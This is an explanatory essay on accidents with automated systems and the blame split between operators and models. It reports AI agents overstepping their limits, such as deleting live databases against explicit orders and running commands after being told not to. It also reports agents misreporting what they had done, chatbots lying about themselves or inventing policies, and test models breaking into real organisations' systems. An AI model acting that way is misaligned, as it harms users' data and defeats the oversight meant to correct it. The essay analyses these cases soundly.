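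Both seem to be partly right. The token limits Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, but Crane needed to restrict what it could do. He wanted to manage domains for live services, so even a token restricted to his live project could presumably have deleted that project's data. Abdelwahab describes a fourth method of access with finer permissions, but Railway designed it for outside apps that users log in to.

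### Kiro and Replit

The Cursor agent found a stray credential, but Amazon's Kiro already had its engineer's access when it caused the outage of December 2025. Employees told the Financial Times that this was because Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator.

Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected". In its public statement, Amazon blames a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that an administrator assigns to a user or program). It says the interruption affected only a tool for viewing cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers asked about it. A senior employee described this and an earlier outage as "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon denies that the earlier event affected its cloud services.

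Replit's case differs from both because the user's instructions were clear. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a freeze he had declared on all changes. According to SaaStr, he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

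Lemkin did make a mistake himself. He assumed that the agent was working on a development database separate from the live one, but they were the same database. SaaStr wonders whether this was "our fault". His assumption was a false belief about the system, so it counts as a mistake in Reason's sense, but a new user could hardly have been expected to guess the truth. It also explains only why the agent could reach the live data, not why it ran a destructive command when it was under orders to change nothing.

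The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement. His experience is another reason to be careful with the explanation that Crane's agent gave, since agents can be wrong about the state of systems they have just damaged.

Crane lists other cases in which agents ignored explicit orders. In December 2025, a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a bug in the feature meant to enforce such limits. Crane was building a case against Cursor, so his list can't be used to estimate how common these failures are. But it suggests that better wording would not have been enough to protect Lemkin.

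### Operator's error or model's error?

Amazon called the Kiro outage "user error, not AI error" and argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. This is clearly true with respect to permissions, since a carelessly written script with the same role could have deleted the same environment.

Those who hold the opposing view compare the agent's actions with what a person would have done. Kiro was assigned to fix a bug and chose to delete and rebuild the environment. An engineer with the same access could have done that, but would probably have looked for a smaller repair first, or at least asked a colleague. Abdelwahab makes a similar point about PocketOS, although he works for the company whose system carried out the deletion. He writes that people know staging and production are different even when the software treats them alike, whereas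 an agent may not.

Amazon is comparing what the access allowed, and its critics are comparing how an agent and a person would use that access. Two questions help to separate the contributions:

- Would the harm have happened if the agent had been able to reach only what its task required? If not, the deployer's choice of permissions contributed.
- Would it have happened if a competent person had received the same instructions and the same access? If not, the model's behaviour contributed.

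The answer to both questions is almost certainly no for PocketOS, and also for Replit, where any competent person would have respected the freeze. Kiro is less certain because Amazon has not published enough about the bug to show how unreasonable it was to rebuild the environment. Any of the three cases could involve both excessive access and an error by the model.

Concentrating on the deployer still makes practical sense. A company can restrict an agent's access immediately but cannot retrain the model, and it should assume that any model will sometimes guess badly. Crane, who puts most of the blame on his suppliers, accepts part of this argument. He concludes that a model may not follow written rules, so access tokens and the services that accept them have to enforce the limits.

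On the other hand, customers buy agents because agents are supposed to use some judgement. Crane had paid for the most expensive model, given it safety rules and relied on guardrails that Cursor advertised. If suppliers can blame every accident on the permissions the customer granted, they have less reason to improve how their agents behave. Customers also cannot restrict access if nobody has told them how far it extends, as happened to Crane with the token and Lemkin with the database.

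Everyone who has given an account of these accidents has an interest in who is blamed. Amazon sells Kiro, so blaming an engineer is better for its business than blaming the agent. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permitted token had caused the deletion, which attributes both the agent and the token to the customer. Crane had angry customers and says little about his decision to keep the token where an agent could find it, except that he would not have stored it if he had known what it could do. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time the data was restored.

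The repairs are perhaps more informative than the statements:

| Case | Instruction | Access | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Change nothing | The live database, which also served for development | Replit separated the two kinds of database, improved recovery and began work on a planning-only mode |
| Kiro, December 2025 | Fix a bug | The engineer's own permissions | Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems and trained staff |
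| PocketOS, April 2026 | A routine staging task | A token for managing domains that was valid for everything | Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs |

Most of these changes limit what an agent can reach or make its actions easier to reverse, and none depends on users writing better instructions. This suggests that even a company that blames the user does not expect more careful wording to prevent the next accident. The companies may have chosen these changes only because they were quick to make, so the table does not show that the models were blameless.

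### False information about the environment

An operator can also give an agent information that is specific, clear and false. This happened in 2026 during tests at Anthropic.

AI companies test whether their models can break into computer systems, partly to find out how dangerous the models are. In a common type of test called capture the flag, the model attacks practice machines to find a hidden piece of text. The practice machines should be cut off from everything else. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that on three occasions a Claude model reached the internet during such a test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

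Anthropic had told the models in all three cases that the environment was a simulation without internet access. In a passage quoted by Capacity, a trade publication, the company says that internet access was available "due to a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". The misunderstanding left the connection open and also made the prompt false, so the models had a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

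Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Both companies' models ended up inside other organisations' systems, but in Anthropic's case the barrier that staff had described to the models did not exist.

Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic regards the incidents as more of an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model pursues something its developers do not want. There is a good case for this view, because the models had instructions to attack and their operator had assured them that they could not reach anything real. Similarly, if a theatre company gives an actor a loaded gun and tells him it contains blanks, most of the blame belongs to whoever was responsible for checking the gun.

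One of the models, however, an internal research model, stopped after concluding that the system it had entered was not part of the exercise. The operator had falsely told it otherwise in the prompt, but this did not make the outcome inevitable. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, each of the three models was working on a different scenario, so the other two may have had weaker clues. The comparison gives some reason to think that model behaviour matters, but does not show how much.

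A model that believed every claim about a simulation would be easy to deceive, but training it to doubt all such claims would make it useless in real simulations. Developers would have to teach models to compare what they have been told with what they find, and to stop when the two conflict. The internal model seems to have done this, but only after it had broken into a company's system.

The false information also went uncorrected for a long time. The earliest incident dates from April, but Anthropic found it only when it began reviewing its test records on 23 July. None of the three organisations had noticed the intrusion before Anthropic contacted them. The false belief that the environment was closed caused the accidents and also helped delay their discovery, because staff who held it had little reason to search the records for outside contact.

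Anthropic suspended all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it saw signs of internet access, and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. It sent notices to the organisations and its evaluation partner on 27 July, but was still trying to reach one of the organisations at the end of the month. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, the company said it had also paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a public incident monitor, adds that Anthropic strengthened its security protocols and made organisational changes.

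The partner shared in the misunderstanding, but Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is sensible for this kind of error, because either company could have checked the network connection before the test began, whereas a model in a test cannot easily find out what the companies agreed about that connection.

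## Misunderstood limits and overreliance

The staff who ran Anthropic's tests were wrong about a network connection. Operators can also overestimate what the system itself can do. A driver who thinks his car will brake for anything in its path stops watching for obstacles, including those the car won't brake for. He can make this mistake without typing a wrong number or giving a vague instruction.

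Overreliance can come about in three ways. The operator may misunderstand what the system can do. He may know its limits but stop watching because it has worked for so long. Or he may follow the system despite having evidence that it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. Many of them also use the term for problems that people miss because the machine raised no alarm. Prevention depends on the cause, since a clear manual may correct a misunderstanding but does nothing for a driver whose mind has wandered.

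### Sources of a wrong picture

Most people see a product's name and advertising long before they read its manual, if they ever do. Systems that use language can also mislead users through the claims they make about themselves. Snapchat's chatbot told a user that it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's, according to Wang and colleagues. Chatbots on Meta's AI Studio claimed to be licensed therapists and made up licence numbers. Cursor's support agent, which signed itself "Sam", told customers that a login bug was expected behaviour under a company policy that did not exist. Customers had little reason to doubt the answer because it came through the company's own support channel.

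Without feedback, users can misjudge a system for a long time. The coding agent of Lovable, a service for building apps, wrote a login check with reversed logic, which blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 apps went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed the records of 18,697 users. Professionals can miss errors too. The consultancy Deloitte delivered a report costing A$440,000 to an Australian government department with references and a court quotation that a language model had invented. An academic outside the firm noticed the errors after publication.

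In these cases the faulty product looked just like a sound one. Someone who had used the same tool for months without noticing a problem would have felt justified in trusting it.

### Why a spotless record is weak evidence

Suppose a driver has made 500 trips with an automated driving system and it has never failed. If the system fails once in 5,000 trips on average, the chance of a record like hers is

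(1 − 1/5,000)^500 ≈ 90%

A driving system that fails once in 5,000 trips has about a 90% chance of completing 500 trips without a failure. A system 200 times safer, which fails once in a million trips, has a 99.95% chance. If a driver initially thinks she is equally likely to have either system, then after 500 trips without a failure she should put the probability that she has the safer one at about 52%.

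She would have to complete about 15,000 trips without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 5,000 trips. At two trips a day, that takes more than 20 years, during which the maker will change the software many times.

If 100,000 customers each make two trips a day with the less safe system, it will fail about 40 times a day. A maker that collects reports from its cars can therefore learn within a week how safe the system is, which an individual customer could not learn in a decade.

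The calculation assumes every trip carries the same risk. Real failures tend to cluster in particular conditions, such as low sun or a lorry turning across the road, which makes personal experience even less useful. A commuter who never meets those conditions has no evidence about how the system would handle them, however many trips she makes.

People learn from experience that a system is unreliable if it fails often. A driver whose car failed once in 50 trips, for example, would almost certainly find out within a few months. Experience misleads people mainly about systems that fail rarely but still too often to be safe, so the problem may well get worse as systems improve.

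Experience with a system also misleads users when its failures are hard to see. Suppose a language model gives one wrong answer in 20, and its user notices only a tenth of the errors. After 100 answers she will have accepted four or five wrong ones, but there is a 61% chance that she has noticed no errors at all and so has no reason from her own experience to doubt the model.

### Bainbridge's ironies

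An operator who understands a system accurately can still fail to watch it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper mostly about chemical plants and power stations, explains why. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can. They leave the operator to do the tasks they could not automate, watch the machine, and take over when it fails.

Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Employers sometimes try to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but she notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but someone then has to notice when the alarm stops working.

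Taking over is harder still. Bainbridge distinguishes three things the operator needs and automation takes away.

- Manual skill. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects. Skill of this kind fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again.
- Knowledge of how the plant behaves. People recall what they use often, and they learn this sort of thing by acting and seeing the result. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute.
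- A sense of the present situation. Operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over in an emergency has no such time and decides on very little information.

An emergency is also likely to require unusual actions, so the operator should be more skilled and less busy than average when it happens. However, automation has eroded her skills, and the fault has given her more to do.

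Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. When an engine lost power on a China Airlines flight, the autopilot held the aircraft steady by lowering a wing, and the crew did not recognise the problem. When they disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled and went into a steep dive that damaged it badly.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. The first people to supervise automated plants had learned their skills by running the plants by hand, and she worried that their successors would never acquire those skills. The same could happen to programmers who learn the trade by reviewing an agent's code, but it is too early to know.

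Some operators are there to handle events that almost never happen. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) warns that people using automated systems for nuclear early warning or command could surrender their judgment to the system in a crisis. It also says that automation, used properly, could make such operations more reliable and give leaders more time to decide. That possibility does not necessarily conflict with Bainbridge's argument, which is about the few occasions when the machine cannot cope. A system can handle those occasions badly and still do better overall than people working by hand.

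### The flight simulator experiments

Bainbridge relied largely on reasoning and other people's observations. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested directly whether people miss more when a machine helps them. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment.

Eighty students flew a simple simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

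Each student met 100 events. For the students with the aid, it stayed silent about six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

| Events | Average with the aid | Average without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Aid correct (88 events) | 83.0 right | 71.9 right |
| Aid silent (6 events) | 2.4 missed | 0.2 missed |
| Aid wrong (6 events) | 3.9 wrong instructions followed | – |
| All 100 events | 88.7 right | 83.7 right |

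Students who had the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of those events. Students who had the aid also followed about 65% of its wrong instructions, although a correct gauge or map was on the same screen.

The abstract of the 1999 paper states that people without the aid did better on a monitoring task. This is true of the six events that the aid missed, but over the whole session (the bottom row) the group with the aid did better. Their supervision, however, added almost nothing to the aid's own score. The aid was right about 88 events, and the people using it scored 88.7, because they made up for between five and six of its 12 errors but got about five events wrong that it had handled correctly.

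Overestimating the aid's reliability cannot explain the students' errors, because they put its accuracy at about 82% when it was 94% by Skitka's measure. Knowing that a machine is fallible is evidently not enough to make people check it. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map missed more events and followed more bad instructions.

Pilots made similar errors to the students, who were working for course credit and had little at stake. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight in which the crew alert system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other signs of an engine fire were available. Nearly all of them shut down the engine in response to the false message. Afterwards, they said in a questionnaire that such a message alone was not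 enough to diagnose a fire.

Adding a second crew member did not improve performance in Skitka's second experiment, which had 144 students and equal numbers of pairs and individuals. Displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction did not help either, nor did telling people that they must verify. Explaining automation bias to them beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 out of six to 2.6, but not the number of events they missed. This fits the idea that missing an event and following a bad instruction are different errors. Someone who knows about automation bias can be suspicious of an instruction, but when the system fails to report an event, she has no instruction to question.

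### Doctors and AI advice

Modern AI explains its advice in fluent prose, and the people receiving that advice may be experts. The best evidence on whether they follow it too readily comes from medicine.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong. An error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than a hospital would knowingly accept, so the study measures how people respond to wrong advice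 rather than how much harm a real product would do.

Much of what researchers call automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice rather than deference to machines in particular. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label. Machines may therefore matter mainly because they give so much advice.

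Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a language-model assistant, CORA, that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they gave their own answer, saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could then change their answer.

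The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 37 improving and one getting worse. Out of 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. The changes were beneficial on average, but a patient whose doctor switched from a right answer to a wrong one would be worse off.

Physicians' belief that the citations supported CORA's answer was strongly associated with better decisions when CORA was right and worse ones when it was wrong. When CORA was right and the physician wrong, 77% of physicians who thought that a citation supported its answer adopted it, compared with 34% of those who did not. When CORA was wrong and the physician right, 23 of 25 physicians who saw no support in the citations kept their own answer, compared with 8 of 23 who did see support.

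These last groups are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. Physicians judged the support for themselves, and those who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have been more inclined to see support for it. Even if this explains part of the effect, citations did not protect the physicians from wrong answers that looked well founded.

Physicians may rely on AI differently in real clinics than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases for specialists. When the researchers looked for signs that physicians had copied the chatbot's assessments, they could barely do better than chance at telling which notes came from physicians who had received its reports. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence against influence, since a doctor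 can follow a suggestion and still write the note in her own words.

### Relying too little

The same physicians who gave up correct answers also rejected much correct advice, adopting CORA's answer in only 64.3% of cases where they were wrong and it was right. Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians would have scored about five percentage points higher on average if they had always copied its answer.

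An earlier trial had a similar result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some physicians access to a language model alongside their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points above the group without it. It apparently could have helped the physicians who had access considerably, but they got very little from it. The trial did not record which advice they rejected, so some of the gap may come from physicians who asked the model poor questions.

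*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a later, more encouraging result, a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Physicians working with the AI were still not clearly better than the AI alone.

In the study of CORA, people trusted the AI too much on some questions and too little on others, which undermines the idea that people simply trust AI too much. A warning to be more sceptical might prevent some harmful changes of mind, but also some useful ones. The results don't show that doctors should copy the model's answers. Copying scores well in a test whose questions resemble those the model handles well, but it removes the only check on the questions where the model fails.

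### What raises and lowers reliance

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to AI when its answers are harder to verify independently, and that junior and non-specialist staff agree with wrong outputs more often. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) notes that people who doubt their own ability tend to seek more advice. AI tools therefore probably have the most influence on the users least able to catch the tools' errors, who also have the most to gain from good advice.

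People may skip checks because failures are rare, and not only because they are lazy. If a system fails once in 5,000 uses and each check takes a minute, a person must spend about 83 hours checking for every failure she finds. That time is well spent if the failure could be a fatal dose, but not if it would be a bad spelling suggestion. However, a person who skips checks on trivial matters may carry the habit over to serious ones.

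The evidence is mixed on whether explanations reduce overreliance, as many designers hope they will. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations increased overreliance, and other research in which they reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. That condition makes sense because an explanation that points to something checkable saves work, while one that only sounds reasonable gives a person another reason to agree. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium*, biased recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

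Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer reduces overreliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. The physicians who used CORA had to decide first, so the study may well understate how often doctors would follow the AI's wrong answers in a clinic where its answer is already on the screen.

Holding people accountable for their accuracy has reduced automation bias in at least one experiment. Complacency also falls sharply when a machine's reliability varies over time rather than staying constant, presumably because people see it fail. Deliberately making a machine less reliable is not a practical remedy, however, and Bainbridge had already warned that adding artificial failures would teach operators to distrust it. Findings on time pressure conflict, even though accident reports often mention haste. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size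 and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. A figure from one setting, such as the 65% in the flight simulator, should therefore not be applied to another.

### Tesla's Autopilot

The fatal crash of a Tesla in Florida in 2016 shows how these causes can build on one another. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, steers the car and controls its speed while the driver supervises. The driver had used it regularly in the months since its release and had posted videos praising it. On his last trip, Autopilot was on for 37 of the 41 minutes. It drove the car under the trailer of a lorry crossing the highway. Wang and colleagues report that his hands were on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds in those 37 minutes, and that the car gave him seven visual and six audible warnings.

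Wang and colleagues see this as a habit the driver formed over months in which the system performed as expected. That is plausible, because several months of good trips would have felt like strong evidence that the system was reliable, even though they would have revealed almost nothing about how the car would respond to a lorry across its path.

The warnings may even have become less effective in the same way. Whenever the car told him to hold the wheel and he soon let go again, nothing bad happened. People learn to ignore false alarms, and every warning before the last few seconds looked like one to him.

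The record can be read in other ways. Hands are an imperfect measure of attention, since a driver can watch the road with his hands in his lap or hold the wheel while looking at a phone. This driver may also have understood the limits quite well and accepted the risk. In Reason's terms that would be a violation rather than a mistake, and better information about Autopilot would not have prevented it. A system that would not keep operating without an attentive driver might have helped in either case.

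Tesla responds to such criticism by saying that Autopilot assists drivers but does not replace them, and that the car warns them to keep their hands on the wheel and remain responsible. The driver on this trip did receive those warnings. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, later investigated a series of Autopilot crashes and concluded that the car's checks on drivers were too weak for a system they could use so freely. Tesla disagreed with the regulator's analysis but issued a recall in 2023.

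Critics, including regulators, have also objected to the name "Autopilot", arguing that it leads buyers to expect a car that drives itself, whatever the manual says. The Florida crash is poor evidence for or against this. A name probably influences people most when they have just bought the car, and this driver had months of experience with his, along with repeated reminders of what he was supposed to do. A false expectation might have led him to take his hands off the wheel the first time, but his own uneventful trips better explain why he kept them off.

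## Use outside the intended domain

The driver who died in Florida was using Autopilot on a highway that other traffic could cross. On a motorway without junctions, a lorry would not have turned across his path. A system that is reliable in the conditions its maker designed it for can be dangerous in others, and a driver can leave those conditions by taking the next exit.

### How engineers define a domain

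An operational design domain is the set of conditions for which a maker designed a system to work. The term comes from driving, where the usual reference is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, gives weather, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features as examples. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) applies the idea to farm machinery.

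SAE International sorts driving automation into levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (a system that can drive wherever a typically skilled person could). Levels 1 to 4 all have limited domains, so it is hard to tell much about what a system can do from its level alone. An airport shuttle on an enclosed track and a driverless car in a city centre can both be Level 4. SAE International therefore pairs the level with the domain and calls the pair a usage specification. For example, a Level 3 feature might drive in heavy traffic on designated motorways. The feature works as designed only when every condition holds, so a designated motorway with too little traffic is outside its domain.

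The level of automation also determines who has to respond when the car leaves its domain. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver supervises throughout and has to notice the exit herself. At Level 3, the system alerts her to take over and must give her enough time to respond. At Level 4, the system has to bring the car to a safe state if nobody takes over.

In its standard 34503, ISO (2023), the international standards body, specifies how to write a domain down. The conditions fall into three groups: scenery (such as junctions and road surfaces), the environment (such as rain, light and data connections) and moving things (such as pedestrians and the vehicle itself). The writer then includes conditions, excludes them or makes them depend on others. An invented specification for a campus shuttle might read:

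- Include: mapped campus roads with a speed limit of 30 km/h or less.
- Exclude: snowfall.
- Conditional: rain of up to 5 mm an hour, at no more than 15 km/h.

ISO wants objective boundaries, such as a rainfall limit in millimetres, which anyone with a rain gauge can apply. A limit of "heavy rain" would leave each reader to decide when to stop the shuttle.

A design domain describes the system, so the deployer still has to compare it with the conditions where the system will work. ISO calls those conditions the target operational domain and warns that no practical definition of a design domain will cover everything that can occur there.

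A system may also work properly beyond its stated limits. SAE International notes that makers may set limits for business reasons, such as expected revenue. Some use outside the domain is therefore harmless, which makes it harder to persuade people to respect the limits that are needed for safety.

### Why a little outside use can dominate the harm

If a maker tests a system only inside its intended domain, the results alone place no limit on how often the system might fail outside it, no matter how many tests the maker runs.

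To extend the result to new conditions, the maker needs a reason to think they resemble the old ones in the ways that matter. Sometimes the resemblance is clear, as with dry asphalt in two neighboring towns. But nobody may know which features of its training examples a learning system relies on. Larwood and colleagues mention the extreme case of a program that effectively learns a lookup table and has no answer for an input outside its training data. Other systems get gradually worse near the edge of the domain, which gives people a chance to notice.

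Suppose a system fails once in 100,000 uses inside its domain and once in 500 outside, and 2% of its use is outside. Its overall failure rate is

0.98 × 0.00001 + 0.02 × 0.002 = 0.0000498

or about one in 20,000, which is five times the rate the maker measured. In a million uses, there would be about 10 failures inside the domain and 40 outside, so 2% of the use would cause 80% of the failures.

Improving the system inside its domain would help little. Halving the failure rate there would reduce total failures from about 50 to 45, while halving the share of outside use would reduce them to about 30. Even if outside use fell to roughly one use in 200, it would still cause half of the failures.

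I chose these figures for illustration; real deployers seldom know either the failure rate outside or how much of their use is outside.

 

### Ways of leaving the domain

A system can leave its domain in five ways, and people are much more likely to notice some of them than others.

- A new place. A delivery robot developed on wide pavements goes to work in a town with narrow ones. The deployer knows about the move but may not know that the width matters. An operator on the spot will probably see the robot struggling.
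- Different people. A hospital adopts a sepsis-warning model developed on other hospitals' patients. Quite possibly nobody notices, because the records have the same format and the alarms look the same. The deployer would have to check the model's results on its own patients.
- A different task. A doctor uses software that sorts scans by urgency to decide whether a patient is ill. The operator makes this change herself, but may not realise that it is one.
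- Different rules. An army sends a combat machine on a peacekeeping mission, or a car crosses a border. The machine's sensors may register nothing unusual, so the deployer has to notice, since it knows the law or the mandate.
- Conditions that change during use. Snow starts to fall, or the wind rises. The operator can notice if she is watching and has a way to measure the change, while the deployer's managers are usually elsewhere.

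Some hospitals use software that looks for a blockage in a large artery of the brain, a common cause of stroke, and moves suspicious scans up the radiologist's queue. The software does not give a diagnosis, and a radiologist still has to read every scan. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to health care providers in April 2022 to remind them what the software was for, in *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022). Radiology Business reports that the FDA had information from real-world use suggesting that providers might not know the software's intended use. The FDA warned that other uses could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death, but the letter did not report a particular patient's death.

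This change of task is dangerous even if the software's accuracy stays the same. When the software misses a blockage in its intended role, the scan stays in its usual place in the queue and the patient loses time. If a doctor takes the lack of an alert to mean that the artery is clear, the same miss can leave a stroke untreated.

### The Melbourne drone show

On 14 July 2023, a company launched 500 drones over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne for a light show and lost 427 of them in the water. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), describes almost second by second how the drones came to operate outside their intended domain.

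Each drone weighed 725 grams and flew itself through a series of timed positions, sometimes about 1.5 metres from its neighbours. The drones had no sensors for avoiding one another, so safety depended on each one reaching its positions on time. The maker, Damoda, set a wind limit of 8 metres per second.

The crew knew wind might be a problem. It had been well above the limit during a test the night before, and they had cut that test to a brief hover with ten drones. The company had asked to hold the show later, but the port authority would close the harbour only for 15 minutes from 18:30. At 18:17, the crew measured 7 metres per second on the ground. The pilot in command had pointed out that they had not tested for gusts at the altitude where the drones would fly. The copilot thought conditions were suitable, and the crew took no more readings.

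The pilot had little time to think about the weather. A boat's mast stood in the drones' path, and moving the show to avoid it took 18 of the last 30 minutes. The ATSB estimates that someone familiar with the procedure would have needed about five. The copilot had flown only one show in the previous six months, so the pilot also did some of the copilot's work. But the copilot was the company's chief remote pilot, which may have given the copilot's opinion of the weather extra weight.

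The wind reached the drones' limit ten seconds after the launch command. Ten seconds later it was 9.9 metres per second, and 85 drones were reporting errors. The swarm moved out over the harbour as programmed, and the wind rose to 18.5 metres per second. Wind force grows roughly with the square of wind speed, so the drones faced about five times the force at their limit. They collided, and at least 11 crossed the geofence, the electronic boundary around the show.

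The pilot ordered the swarm to hold its position, but the motors were already too weak to do that and keep the drones in the air. Most sank slowly into the harbour. Ordering them all back would probably have caused more collisions, so the crew may not have had a good command to give by the time they understood that something was wrong.

The control software displayed the wind speed in a corner of the screen throughout. Damoda had added the display in a recent version, and the company had given its pilots no formal training on that version. Neither crew member knew the display existed. The software did not sound an alarm when the wind passed the limit. It reported that drones were out of position but classed those errors as information for the pilot to monitor.

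The company had also written a plan for windy conditions, and five weeks before the accident it had added the option of testing the wind with a single drone. It attached the plan to the documents for the event but never put the test into the checklists that crews used. The same revision raised the company's own wind limit from 7.2 to 7.9 metres per second, which removed nearly all the margin below Damoda's limit.

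In Reason's terms, the launch was probably a mistake, since the pilot seems to have hoped that the wind higher up would be acceptable. The pilot's decision to raise the top of the show to 126 metres to clear the mast looks more like a violation, because the pilot knew that the permitted maximum was 120. The distance to a public jetty was also too short, at about 50 metres instead of at least 70. The ATSB found that neither breach contributed to the accident, but they increased the danger to bystanders. At the wind speeds the drones encountered, a safe distance would have been more than 100 metres.

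The company now tests the wind with individual drones and has defined points at which the crew must decide whether to continue. The ATSB recommended that Damoda add an alarm, which Damoda said was technically possible. The ATSB did not count the missing alarm as a cause, because it could not tell whether an alarm would have made the crew understand a display they had never noticed. The ATSB is also investigating the loss of 89 drones at a show over Sydney Harbour in May 2026 and has not yet published a cause (ATSB, 2026).

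### Why people go outside

While the Melbourne pilot knew the wind limit, the doctors the FDA wrote to may not have known what their software was for. SAE International expects makers to explain a system's limits in places such as the owner's manual, but this does little to help someone who learned to use the system from a colleague.

Past success also encourages people to continue. The pilot had flown more than 30 shows without incident, and the company had never cancelled one because of wind. Like the Autopilot driver's months of good trips, this record was weak evidence of safety, and even weaker evidence of safety on a windy night if most of the shows took place in lighter winds.

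Local pressures can matter more than either. The client had paid for a show and advertised it, the company's new chief executive had travelled to watch it, and the harbour would be closed for only 15 minutes. Cancelling was certain to cause problems immediately, while launching only might. The ATSB also suggests that the crew may have accepted more risk because they were in little danger themselves.

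BioWorld notes that American clinicians remain free to use medical products outside their labelled purpose. There is a good case for that freedom, because sometimes no better option exists. A doctor whose patient belongs to a group that no maker has tested may have to choose between an unproven tool and none. A tool that fails once in 500 uses could still be the better choice, provided that she knows she is using it outside its domain and checks the result accordingly. The stroke software was more worrying because its users may not have known they were using it outside its domain.

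### How a system can detect an exit

If people cannot be relied on to notice when a system is outside its intended domain, the system might detect this itself. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) sets out what this requires, using automated trucks that drive between depots as its example. The truck must classify the current conditions correctly, recognise that they fall outside the permitted ones, and then carry out a safe manoeuvre. In Melbourne, the software measured the wind, but the pilot had to compare the measurement with the limit and respond, and did not know that the measurement existed.

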